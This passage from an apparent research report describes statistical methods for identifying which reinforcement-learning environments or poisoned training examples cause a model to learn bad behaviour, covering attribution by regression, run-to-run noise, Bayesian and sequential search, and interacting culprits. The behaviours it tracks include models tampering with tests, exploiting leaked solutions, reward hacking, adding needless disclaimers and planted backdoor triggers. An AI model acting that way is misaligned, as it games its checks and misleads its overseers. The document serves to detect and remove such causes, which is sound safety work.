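Lin and colleagues report training M = c k log2 N models, where c is a constant they varied. The table gives their main results. A warm start is a form of branching that takes the fully trained model and briefly continues training it on the chosen subset.

| Data | Suspects | Poisoned | Training | c | Models, approx. | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
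| Poison Frogs (subtly altered CIFAR-10 images) | 4,960 | 10 | from scratch | 8 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-50 | 50,000 | 50 | from scratch | 16 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR10-50 | 50,000 | 50 | warm start | 24 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR10-20 | 49,970 | 20 | from scratch | 8 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR10-20 | 49,970 | 20 | warm start | 48 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| Handwritten digits, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | from scratch | 16 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
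| ImageNet photographs, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | warm start | 12 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon book reviews, by group of users | 1,000 | 11 | warm start | 24 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The method rarely flagged clean suspects, but it often missed a large share of the poisoned ones. This is tolerable if the developer checks the list with a final leave-out test. However, for the book reviews, Lin and colleagues trained more than twice as many models as there were suspects, so testing each suspect separately would have taken fewer runs.

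Varying the share of data in each subset was essential. When Lin and colleagues fixed this share, p, at one half for the handwritten digits and trained the same number of models, recall fell from 78.9% to 7.8%. No single value of p worked well on every dataset, and even within CIFAR10-20 the best value differed between test images.

Warm starts cut the training time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9 on CIFAR10-50. But a warm-started model has to unlearn the attack, and even a few remaining poisoned images can sustain it. On CIFAR10-20 with c = 8, recall was 0.8% with warm starts and 58.8% from scratch. Increasing c to 48 raised warm-start recall to 64.8%. This required six times as many models, but if the time per model was similar on the two datasets, it still took less than half as long as training from scratch with c = 8.

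For three culprits among 4,096 environments, log2 N is 12, so M = 36c:

| c | Runs |
|---|---|
| 8 | 288 |
| 12 | 432 |
| 16 | 576 |
| 24 | 864 |
| 48 | 1,728 |

Repeated halving takes 36 runs in the noiseless case, so c is effectively the number of training runs divided by 36. Even the smallest value in the table means 288 runs, which is easy with a small image classifier and very hard with a large language model. No published experiment establishes the right c for environments. It could be lower than in the table, because most of these experiments were designed to explain a single prediction, which is noisier than a behaviour score averaged over many prompts. It could also be higher, because reinforcement learning results vary so much between seeds.

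Accidental defects may be harder to find than deliberate poison. Lin and colleagues also trained about 2,700 models on ten ImageNet classes, with nothing planted in the data, to explain ordinary predictions. Their usual choice of λ selected few or no images, so they loosened it. Removing the images selected with the looser setting lowered the model's confidence in the prediction much more than removing random images did.

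### Several behaviours from one set of models

In a random design, the choice of subsets doesn't depend on the behaviour under investigation, so the developer can train the models once and score each for several behaviours, such as tampering with tests, writing notes to a reviewer and adding needless disclaimers. Each score requires an extra evaluation and its own regression. A search by halving can share only the first few runs between behaviours, because different behaviours soon require searching different halves of the list.

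Lin and colleagues tested this on three attacks in the same CIFAR-10 training set, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned images. Using one set of models, they found the images responsible for each attack with precision of 96% to 97% and recall of 66% to 90%. Another method, which detects unusual training examples, put nearly all the poisoned images into one cluster with many clean ones, so it did not separate the attacks.

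A developer who keeps the trained models can also use them to investigate a behaviour that somebody notices months later. But the fork point has to come before any behaviour of interest begins, and the share of suspects in each run has to work whether culprits are common or rare. Drawing that share from a list of values, as Lin and colleagues do, helps with the second requirement.

### Grouping environments by source

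Lin and colleagues also tested a hierarchical design, which would suit environments that come from shared pipelines. They divided about 307,000 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups of up to 1,000, according to when each person first posted, and poisoned the reviews of 15 users in two of the groups. To make a subset, they chose groups at random and then chose users at random within those groups. One regression identified the poisoned groups. A second regression, on the same models, had a variable for every group but had variables only for those users who were in the groups already identified.

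With 1,588 models, this design found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false positives, while the ordinary design found none. Recall for whole groups was good with even fewer models, so a developer with a small budget might be able to identify the pipeline at fault but not the specific environments.

If 4,096 environments came from 64 pipelines of 64 each, and three culprits were in two of those pipelines, the second regression would cover 64 pipelines and 128 environments instead of all 4,096. The advantage depends on the culprits being concentrated in a few pipelines. In the Amazon experiment, all 15 culprits were in two of the 308 groups. That concentration is plausible for a faulty pipeline but less so for unrelated bugs.

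### Later work on language models

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applied the same regression to language models without the retraining. It traced predictions to individual pretraining examples, mainly in models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The largest setting used only 1,000 random subsets for about N = 11.4 million examples. If about k = 50 examples matter for a given prediction, k log(N/k) is about 617, so 1,000 subsets is reasonable in theory.

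For each subset, Dagli and colleagues trained a small "steering operator", which changes a fixed model's output according to its internal activations. They trained it to imitate the effect of training on that subset by making the subset's examples more likely and leaving predictions on other text alone. They then applied all 1,000 operators to a test prompt and used a LASSO-type regression to estimate which examples were responsible. On pretraining data, these estimates predicted the results for whole subsets (the usual measure of accuracy) better than the best existing methods, and the method was over 12 times faster. Assigning each example to a fixed number of subsets worked better than assigning examples by independent coin flips, as it does in group testing.

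The method assumes that a subset's effect is the sum of its members' effects, and operator training penalises any departure from this. The regression's success is therefore weak evidence that the effects of real retraining add up. The method would be harder to apply to environments, because an operator learns from fixed text, whereas in an environment the model writes its own attempts, which change as it learns. A steering operator trained on rollouts from one checkpoint could imitate what the model would learn from those rollouts, but not a shortcut the model would discover only later.

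## Noise between training runs

The run counts for halving, Hwang's algorithm and the noiseless random designs assume that every test gives the right answer. Real tests will sometimes be wrong, because a poisoned environment in the mix may fail to teach the behaviour, or a model trained on a harmless group may score high by luck. Repeats reduce these errors, but the developer first has to know whether to repeat the measurement or the training, since each removes a different part of the noise.

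### Evaluation noise and training noise

Evaluation noise comes from measuring a trained model on a finite number of outputs. If a model tampers with tests in 20% of its attempts, a sample of 100 attempts could easily show 16% or 24%. Training noise is the difference in true rates between models trained on the same environments with different seeds. If the developer trains n models and scores m outputs from each, the variance of the average score is

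(s_train² + p(1 − p)/m) / n,

where p is the rate of the behaviour and s_train is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs. Raising m shrinks only the second term. With p at 20% and s_train at 4 points, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 5.7 points when m is 100, 4.5 when it is 400 and 4.1 when it is 1,600. Beyond a few hundred outputs, only more runs help.

Too few outputs can still make a comparison unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on a few GPUs, describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% when the set grew to 500. For a rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

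Studies differ on whether evaluation or training adds more noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points when it re-evaluated the same checkpoints, and 0.3 points between three training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained small agents in a grid world, attributed 16% of the variance between seeds to evaluation for one type of network and 37% for another. Which source is larger depends on the task and the size of the test set, so a developer has to measure both.

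One trained model is enough to estimate evaluation noise, because its outputs are separate draws. Estimating training noise takes several trained models because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, one training seed can shift the answers to many questions together. For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a substitute that takes less compute, which is to measure the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run. Verma warns that this variation does not show how many seeds a comparison needs. That is probably true for misbehaviour, because a run that never learned to cheat shows almost no variation in cheating between its checkpoints, even if half of the runs with other seeds cheat constantly.

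### Where training noise comes from

Training noise has at least four sources.

- Seeded random choices. Besides the order of tasks and the sampled words, these include the starting values of any new weights.
- Timing. When a system generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time, small delays change which rollouts reach which update.
- Rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may change this order when it processes a request alongside more or fewer others. Splitting the model across a different number of chips has a similar effect, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).
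- The environments themselves. A timestamp, a randomly named folder or an AI judge that changes its mind can alter what the model sees or the reward it gets.

Fixing the seed removes only the first of these. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, from the documentation for the training program retrain, describes repeating a single update from the same weights, batch and random state. The resulting weight changes still differed from one another by about 8% of their size.

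Engineers can also remove rounding differences, but the model then runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a model, though the first version of its method reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The company then worked with another project to extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

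### Why matched seeds are not enough

Giving two branches the same seed makes it easier to attribute a difference between them to the environments. This works fairly well when the training data are fixed. *GSLM2* (2026) trained a speech model eight times with one seed, and the variance of the results was less than a tenth of the variance across different seeds.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. Suppose two branches share a seed and every setting, except that a trusted environment replaces C in one of them. The first batch that would have included C now contains a different task, so the update differs slightly. The two models then assign slightly different probabilities to each word. Soon the same random number selects different words in the two branches, and the rest of that rollout diverges. Its reward may change, which changes the advantages of every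 rollout in its group and so the next update. After enough steps, the random variation in one branch is largely independent of that in the other.

Perfect reproducibility does not solve this problem, because an exact replay contains no new information about chance.

Matched seeds may still help somewhat. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training algorithms on three matched seeds, and one beat the other by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with the roughly 0.76 expected from unrelated seeds given the spread of each algorithm's scores. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a smaller benefit from matching. However, three pairs is a small sample, and mathematics scores rise more steadily than misbehaviour does. Matching requires no extra compute, so a developer may as well do it, but should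 plan for as many repeats as unrelated seeds would need.

### How much runs differ

Recent measurements suggest that benchmark scores vary by about a point between seeds in well-tuned runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools, scores from three near-identical runs had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0 points on two groups of benchmarks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), scores from two seeds differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark but one, where the gap was 4.0. Verma's runs were noisier, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

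The spread can also depend on the starting model. *PRIOR* (2026) trained two versions of a model with the same reinforcement learning on three seeds each, and the standard deviations were 0.19 and 1.08 points. With so few seeds, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a run with poisoned environments is as noisy as a control run.

Behaviours seem to vary more than skills between training runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter coding model had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points across three seeds, while the rates of specific kinds of failure had standard deviations of up to 3.3 points. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depended on its written reasoning, and three seeds with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant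 within its run despite the change of sign between runs, because the significance tests covered only evaluation noise. Nautiyal's planted behaviour varied more than any of these, at 100%, 40% and 70%.

### When the average describes no actual run

The timing of misbehaviour can vary as much as its amount. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a way to confine bad behaviour to a special context. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that associated unsafe behaviour with an invented token, then rewarded it for giving dangerous advice while the token was in the prompt, over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran this on several seeds, along with comparison models trained without the documents or on different ones, and tracked how often the models gave misaligned answers with and without the token.

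O'Brien and colleagues plot each seed separately in an appendix. Runs of the same model began to misbehave several hundred steps apart, and some had not misbehaved by the end of training. They note that the mean curve therefore combines runs at different stages of the same transition and matches no single run. In a second experiment, the model also earned reward for following formatting instructions. This skill improved steadily in every run, so its mean curve was representative.

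Models trained with different seeds also learned different things. O'Brien and colleagues told three versions of one model, each trained with a different seed, that they were *not* in the special context. One version gave misaligned answers on both sets of test questions, another gave dangerous advice but was less misaligned on general questions, and the third was less misaligned on both.

This can lead a search to blame harmless environments. Suppose that with a poisoned environment in the mix, seven seeds in ten reach a cheating rate of 90% by the end of the branch and three stay at 2%. The mean is about 64%, although no run is near it. If removing some harmless environments delays the onset, so that only four seeds in ten reach 90% in time, the mean falls to 37%. That looks like evidence that the removed environments caused nearly half of the cheating.

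For a behaviour like this, the developer should check each run separately and count how many developed it. The best way to combine repeated runs also changes. In this example, a single run misses the poisoned environment 30% of the time. If the developer trains three runs and calls the test positive when most of them show cheating, the miss rate is still 22%. Calling it positive when any of the three shows cheating lowers the miss rate to 2.7%. This rule causes more false alarms, but if a harmless mix produces cheating in only 2% of runs, the false-alarm rate for three runs is about 6%.

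The size of this problem seems to depend on the training recipe. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, the error in predicting the onset from other seeds averaged 24%, but it was about 9% for one recipe and 45% for another.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

When scores vary smoothly around a mean, a standard formula gives the number of runs. Suppose the developer compares two mixes, with n runs of each, and the scores within each mix have standard deviation s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). To detect a true difference d, the developer needs

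n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

runs per mix, where z_a depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms and z_b on the acceptable rate of misses.

Suppose that removing a group of environments lowers the behaviour score by 7 points and s is 4 points. For a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate, z_a is 1.645. For 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the difference), z_b is 1.282. The formula gives

n = 2 × 2.927² × 16 / 49 ≈ 5.6,

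or six runs of each mix. If the developer has to estimate s from the same twelve runs, seven of each would be safer.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. For a standard deviation s of 5 points, a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, Verma calculates 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. In one of Verma's comparisons, a training setup with about a third of the standard deviation needed six or seven seeds instead of 56.

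Every test in a search can use the same control runs. If the developer has already repeated the all-suspects-out control many times, its mean is known almost exactly, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and three runs of each new mix are enough to detect the 7-point difference. The repeated controls also provide the estimate of s. They should be evaluated in the same way as the tests so that the estimate includes both kinds of noise. Anthropic relied on such an estimate when it judged that the Mythos 5 regression was within normal variance.

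A few repeats give only a rough estimate of s. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about half to six times the estimate with three runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten. *CRAX* (2026), which ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated control tasks, also warns that small numbers of seeds can understate the variance.

### How errors accumulate

Finding one poisoned environment among 4,096 by repeated halving takes twelve tests. If each test is 95% reliable, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.95¹², or 54%. At 90% reliability, it is 28%. For a 95% chance of finding the poisoned environment, each test would have to be 99.6% reliable.

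If the search wrongly rules out the poisoned environment, almost every later test is negative, whereas a search that still includes it should get a mixture of results. The developer can also check the final answer with repeated leave-in runs of that one environment. With these checks, the developer can tell that the search went wrong, but still has to find out at which step.

Repeating each test and taking a majority vote reduces errors caused by noise. If each run has a 10% error rate, a majority of five runs is wrong 0.86% of the time. Twelve such votes take 60 runs and are all correct about 90% of the time. Stopping each vote as soon as three runs agree gives the same results with an average of 3.3 runs per vote, or about 40 in total.

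Voting assumes that the runs' errors are independent. If every branch is too short for the behaviour to develop, all five runs will give the same wrong answer.

Even 40 runs is well above the theoretical minimum. A test with error rate q provides at most 1 − h(q) bits, or 0.53 bits at 10% error, where h is the binary entropy function used above for noiseless tests. Identifying one culprit among 4,096 takes 12 bits, so a reliable search needs about 12/0.53, or 23, runs. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) states the general form of this bound and calls it folklore.

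### Keeping a probability for every suspect

Majority voting is inefficient because it puts the same effort into every step and then permanently discards half of the list. A Bayesian search keeps every environment on the list, assigns each a probability of being the poisoned one, and updates all the probabilities after each run.

1. Start with equal probabilities, or with unequal ones if there are grounds for suspicion.
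2. Choose a set of suspects whose probabilities add up to about one half. When false alarms and misses are equally likely, this is the most informative split.
3. Train on that set and the trusted environments, and measure the behaviour score.
4. If the test is positive, multiply the probability of each suspect in the mix by 0.9 and of each other suspect by 0.1 (for a 10% error rate). If it is negative, do the opposite. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
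5. Stop when one suspect passes a chosen level, such as 95%.

The table follows three updates for eight suspects with one culprit among them.

| Suspect | Start | Run 1: A, B, C, D in the mix, positive | Run 2: A, B, E, F in the mix, positive | Run 3: A, C, E, G in the mix, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 22.5% | 40.5% | 8.1% |
| B | 12.5% | 22.5% | 40.5% | 72.9% |
| C | 12.5% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
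| D | 12.5% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| E | 12.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| F | 12.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| G | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| H | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Ordinary halving would now identify B as the poisoned environment, with a 27% chance of being wrong. The Bayesian search instead tests B alone. A positive result raises the probability for B to 96% and ends the search. A negative result leaves A, B, D and F at 23% each. If D is the poisoned environment and run 2 was a false positive, the Bayesian search can still find it, whereas halving would have eliminated D two runs earlier.

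By a rough calculation, this search would need about 25 runs on average to reach 95% confidence with 4,096 suspects and a 10% error rate.

| Method, one culprit among 4,096 | Runs | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, one run per step | 12 | 28% |
| Halving, majority of five | 60 | 90% |
| Halving, each vote stopped once three runs agree | about 40 on average | 90% |
| Bayesian search | about 25 on average | 95% |

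The Bayesian search saves compute but not necessarily time. If each run takes two days, 25 runs in sequence take 50 days, while the majority-vote search can finish in 24 days because the five repeats of each test can run in parallel. A compromise is to choose several different sets at once and update on all the results together.

The update can also use the score itself. Suppose scores average 10% without the poisoned environment and 17% with it, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A score of 20% is then about 17 times as likely with the environment as without it, while a score of 14% is only 1.2 times as likely. A yes-or-no threshold at 13.5% would count both scores as equal evidence.

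### Google's search for faulty code changes

Software engineers already use this kind of search on a large scale. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Google uses to find which code change made an automated test start failing. Google does not run every test on every change, so many changes may have gone in since the test last passed. The usual method is bisection, which tests the version in the middle and uses the result to choose which half to search next. But some tests are flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, and one flaky failure can lead bisection to the wrong change.

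The algorithm, FACF, assigns a probability to each change and another to the possibility that there is no culprit and the original failure was a flake. Google treats a pass as fully reliable, so a pass at version i clears every change up to and including i. A failure at version i leaves the weight of those changes the same and multiplies the weights of all later changes and of the "no culprit" option by the test's estimated flake rate. FACF next tests the version at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. Google's production version starts with unequal probabilities.

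Henderson and colleagues compared ten variants of FACF and bisection on 13,600 test breakages. About 60% had a real culprit, and the rest were flakes. An automatic verifier established the right answers by rerunning the tests at least eight times for each check.

Every version of FACF was more accurate overall than every version of bisection, including those that retried each test. When there was a real culprit, the advantage was small. The production version of FACF was right about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for bisection without retries. When the failure was a flake, FACF was far more accurate and used slightly fewer test executions than even bisection without retries. Across all breakages, bisection without retries used the fewest executions and production FACF used the second fewest. For real culprits alone, bisection with one or two runs per version used fewer executions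 than any form of FACF, which occasionally needed a very large number. As retries were added to bisection, its accuracy levelled off while its executions kept rising in proportion to the number of retries.

The verified answers came from FACF's own conclusions in production, which may favour it somewhat, since a breakage it got wrong was less likely to have a verified culprit. The large gain on flakes also depends on how common flakes are at Google.

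The "no culprit" option would be valuable in a search over environments, because the behaviour may come from an earlier stage of training. The rest of the method needs changes, mostly because environments, unlike code changes, have no order. Version 50 of the code contains every change up to 50, so a developer can only test all the changes up to some point. With environments, the developer can test any subset and can nearly always find one close to an even split. But a faulty code change normally makes every later version fail the test, so the search only has to find where the failures begin. If several environments are culprits, they could be any combination, so there are many more possible answers.

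The errors also tend to be false negatives rather than false positives. A Google test is assumed never to pass by accident, but a model can easily fail to learn a bad habit from a poisoned environment. A negative test run should therefore lower the probability that the suspected environments in the mix are poisoned, but not to zero.

One-sided errors are less damaging than errors in both directions. If 30% of the tests that should be positive come out negative, and none that should be negative come out positive, a well-chosen run still provides up to 0.50 bits of information. If 30% of each kind come out wrong, it provides at most 0.12 bits.

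### Stopping early

The Bayesian search stops when the evidence is strong enough, and the same idea works for a single comparison. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds up the evidence after each observation and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. For scores that average 10% or 17% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a run with score x contributes

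7(x − 13.5) / 16,

which is the logarithm of how much likelier that score is with a culprit in the mix than without one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the developer declares the test positive when the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and negative when it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

Suppose the first run scores 16% and the second 19%. They contribute 1.09 and 2.41, for a total of 3.50, so the test is positive after two runs. On average, the sequential test needs a little over two runs, compared with three for a fixed number of repeats. For a difference of 3.5 points, it needs about seven runs on average, compared with twelve.

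The developer has to set the limits before the first run. Doing an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate far above the nominal 5%.

### Noisy tests with several culprits

When there are several culprits, the minimum number of runs grows in proportion to the information needed to identify them. For three culprits among 4,096 suspects, the counting bound gives 33.4 bits, which requires at least 34 runs if tests are always right and about 63 if 10% of results are wrong. A Bayesian search could keep a probability for each of the 11 billion possible sets of three, but in practice it would need an approximation.

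The random designs need a different decoding rule, because a single false negative clears a culprit. In the 116-run design for three culprits, each culprit appears in about 29 runs. At 10% error, the chance that all 29 come out positive is about 5%. With a noise-tolerant rule, the developer instead scores each suspect by the share of positive results among the runs that contain it. In this design, the expected share is 90% for a culprit and 56% for a harmless environment, and the developer needs enough runs to tell the two apart for all 4,096 suspects.

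Scarlett (2018) showed in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* that a two-round search can get close to the minimum number of tests needed when results are noisy, at least for large pools with few culprits.

1. Run a random fixed design and pick the k suspects that best explain the results. A few of them may be wrong.
2. Test each of those k suspects separately several times and keep those that are positive at least half the time. In the same round, run new random groups of the remaining suspects to catch any culprits that the first round missed.

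For k culprits and an error rate of q, the individual tests add about k ln k / (½ ln(1/(4q(1 − q)))) runs. With three culprits and a 10% error rate, this is between six and seven runs, but the formula describes very large problems. It would be more realistic to test each of three candidates five times, which takes 15 runs.

Scarlett's first round uses a decoder that is impractical to compute for large problems, and a practical one needs about 1.44 times as many runs in that round. *An Efficient Algorithm for Capacity-Approaching Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2019) later addressed this problem. Scarlett also proved that noise sometimes makes extra tests necessary, even when testing is adaptive. An adaptive search without noise can approach the counting bound whenever culprits are a vanishing share of a large pool. Under symmetric noise, the number of tests must grow at least as fast as k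 log k, so the search can't approach the corresponding bound when there are many culprits.

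## Culprits that act only in combination

The searches described so far rely on the OR model, in which a test is positive exactly when the mix contains at least one culprit. Training may not fit this model. Two environments may do harm only together, the effects of many weak ones may add up, one may hide another's effect, and the order of training may matter. Halving fails differently in each case, sometimes by giving a wrong answer that looks reliable.

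### Joint causes

A joint cause is a set of environments that produces the behaviour only when all of them are in the mix. For a pair, B and G:

| B in the mix | G in the mix | Test |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | negative |
| yes | no | negative |
| no | yes | negative |
| yes | yes | positive |

Suppose a developer halves a pool of eight environments, A to H. The run with A to D is negative, so the developer infers that the culprit is among E to H. The run with E and F is negative, which leaves G and H. The run with G alone is negative, so the developer concludes that the culprit is H, which is harmless. A leave-in test of H would expose the mistake. If the developer instead tests both halves at each step, both are negative at the first split, and the search stops without identifying a culprit.

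A random split separates a given pair about half the time, so the search may run for several steps before it fails. But a search that narrows to a single environment must separate the pair at some step.

GRPO offers a plausible way for joint causes to arise. Some training programs discard any group of rollouts that all earned the same reward. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) points out that an environment's real share of the training is then proportional to

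(its nominal share) × (the fraction of its groups with mixed rewards).

Suppose the model finds the exploit in G in 0.1% of attempts, and honest attempts always fail. With 16 rollouts per group, only 1.6% of G's groups have mixed rewards, so G has almost no influence. If B teaches the model a related trick that raises the success rate in G to 10%, about 81% of G's groups have mixed rewards, and G's influence grows about fiftyfold.

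Some real flaws look related enough to act in combination. Besides the MiMo tasks whose repositories still contained the solution, Zarov and colleagues found a set of coding tasks that exposed the fix through the version history. A model that learned to search the history in one set could probably find solutions the same way in the other. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and no published experiment appears to have shown it with a pair of environments.

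### Thresholds

Many environments may each push the model slightly towards a behaviour that appears only when enough of them are present. With six weak culprits and a threshold of three:

| Weak culprits in the mix | Test |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | negative |
| 3 or more | positive |

Halving the pool always gives at least one positive half, because one half must contain at least three of the six culprits. If that half contains exactly three, the next split will probably divide them two and one, and both halves will test negative. Testing every environment separately would not help either, because each would test negative on its own.

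Sometimes culprits appear to act only in combination because of where the developer set the cut-off for a positive test. If each weak culprit adds two points to the score and the cut-off is five points above the baseline, a test needs three culprits to come out positive. Ordinary regression on the raw scores would then find the culprits, given enough runs to detect two-point effects.

### Suppressors

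A suppressor is an environment that hides another's effect. Here B suppresses C:

| C in the mix | B in the mix | Test |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | negative |
| yes | no | positive |
| no | yes | negative |
| yes | yes | negative |

Biologists and chemists know this problem as group testing with inhibitors. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) formally defines the standard version, in which a single inhibitor makes any test that includes it negative. The search starts because the original model misbehaved, so the suspect pool cannot contain an inhibitor that strong. Any suppressor in the pool must be weaker or hide only some of the culprits.

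Suppose C and F are both culprits and B suppresses only C. The run with A to D is negative because of B, so the developer clears all four and then finds F by halving the rest. The final check, with everything except F, is also negative, so the search ends with C still in the pool. If the developer later drops B for an unrelated reason, the behaviour returns. Anthropic's removal of alignment environments from the Mythos 5 run may have had a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found, in one of its settings, that training on robust environments reduced the misalignment that otherwise followed from reward hacking.

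### Order effects

The same environments can give different results in a different order. If C teaches the trick that makes D exploitable, D does harm only after C:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| C only | negative |
| D only | negative |
| C, then D | positive |
| D, then C | negative |

When the developer draws a new random order for every run, an order effect looks like training noise. The same subset tests positive in one run and negative in the next, and the halving search follows whichever result it gets. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original schedule and putting each trusted replacement in the slot of the environment it replaces. C then always comes before D when both are present, so the order effect behaves like any other joint cause. To check whether order matters, the developer can repeat a positive run with the schedule reversed.

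Order should matter less when all the environments are mixed together throughout training than when training has distinct stages, because with mixing the model keeps returning to D after it has learned from C.

### Telling an interaction from noise

A positive group that splits into two negative halves is the usual sign of a joint cause or a threshold. But noise can produce the same pattern, since a half containing a single culprit may have tested negative by chance, or the group's original positive may have been false. Repeating the tests on the group and both halves usually shows whether noise was responsible. If it was, one of the halves will soon test positive, or the whole group will test negative.

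In the earlier example, a mix with a culprit produces cheating on 70% of seeds and a harmless mix on 2%. Suppose each half is run three times. If one half contained a culprit, all six runs would be negative about 2.5% of the time. If the cheating required several environments together and the split had separated them, all six would be negative about 89% of the time. Six negative runs therefore favour a joint cause by about 35 to 1, provided the whole group stays positive when repeated.

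If scores vary smoothly, the developer can measure the interaction directly. For two halves A and B, it is

I = f(A ∪ B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅).

I is zero if the effects of the two halves add up, positive if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they are redundant or one suppresses the other. Suppose the whole group scores 17%, while each half and the trusted set score 10%, so that I is 7 points. If runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated controls have already established the scores of the whole group and the trusted set, six runs of each half are enough to detect this interaction with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. With a single culprit, the half containing it would score 17% and I would be zero.

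Repeating the random split of the group gives a rough idea of how many environments act together to cause the problem. If there are two, they land on the same side in about half of the splits. With three, this happens in about a quarter of splits, and with five, in about a sixteenth.

### Delta debugging

Programmers have a standard method, delta debugging, for finding causes with several parts. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) described it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Its minimising version shrinks an input that crashes a program until every remaining piece is needed to cause the crash, and it can also be applied to a set of environments.

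1. Split the current set into two groups and test each one. If a group is positive, continue with that group alone.
2. If none is positive, test the set with each group left out in turn. If one of these tests is positive, discard the group left out.
3. If none of these is positive either, split the set into twice as many groups and repeat.
4. Stop when the groups are single environments and no more can go.

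Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, traces an example with eight elements, three of which are jointly necessary. The search is shown below with the elements relabelled as environments and A, G and H as the joint cause.

| Mixes tested | Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD, EFGH | both negative | split into quarters |
| AB, CD, EF, GH | all negative | leave out one quarter at a time |
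| CDEFGH, ABEFGH | negative, positive | discard C and D |
| ABGH | positive | discard E and F |
| A, B, G, H | all negative | leave out one environment at a time |
| BGH, AGH | negative, positive | discard B |
| AH, AG | both negative | stop with A, G and H |

Zeller counts 19 tests, but two of them repeat earlier subsets, so 17 runs are enough. Leaving out each environment in turn, and discarding it if the rest still test positive, takes only eight. Delta debugging saves runs when the pool is large and the cause involves few environments. With a single culprit, it needs at most 2 log2 N tests, or 24 for 4,096 environments. In the worst case it needs N² + 3N, or almost 16.8 million for the same pool.

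The result is only locally minimal. Removing any *one* environment from it makes the behaviour disappear, but removing two at once might not if suppressors are involved, and the pool may contain a smaller cause elsewhere. The method also finds only one cause at a time. In one of Zeller's cases, a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser contained several copies of the faulty element, and the search returned one of them. The developer has to repair what the search found and run it again on the rest.

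The Mozilla search reduced 95 user actions to three and 896 lines of the page to one. It took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a computer of the time, but 139 training runs would be far more expensive.

Zeller also found that a loose test can lead to the wrong cause, because the shortened input may crash the program in a different way from the original. A behaviour score that counts every kind of cheating has the same weakness. A search for the environments that teach a model to edit test files might instead find ones that teach it to look up answers.

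### Learning a hidden hypergraph

The developer can find a joint cause faster by halving the list of environments to leave out. This works because leaving environments out follows the OR model. If B and G are both necessary, a run is negative whenever it leaves out either one. The most informative first run keeps about 71% of the suspects, because it then has about a 50% chance of keeping both B and G.

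*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) develops this idea for chemicals that react only in certain groups. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some subsets of them, called edges. Here each environment is a point and each joint cause is an edge. To find one edge, the paper's procedure finds a necessary environment, keeps it in every later run, and then looks for the other environments in that edge.

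| Run | In the mix | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E to H | negative | A to D include a necessary environment |
| 2 | C to H | negative | it is A or B |
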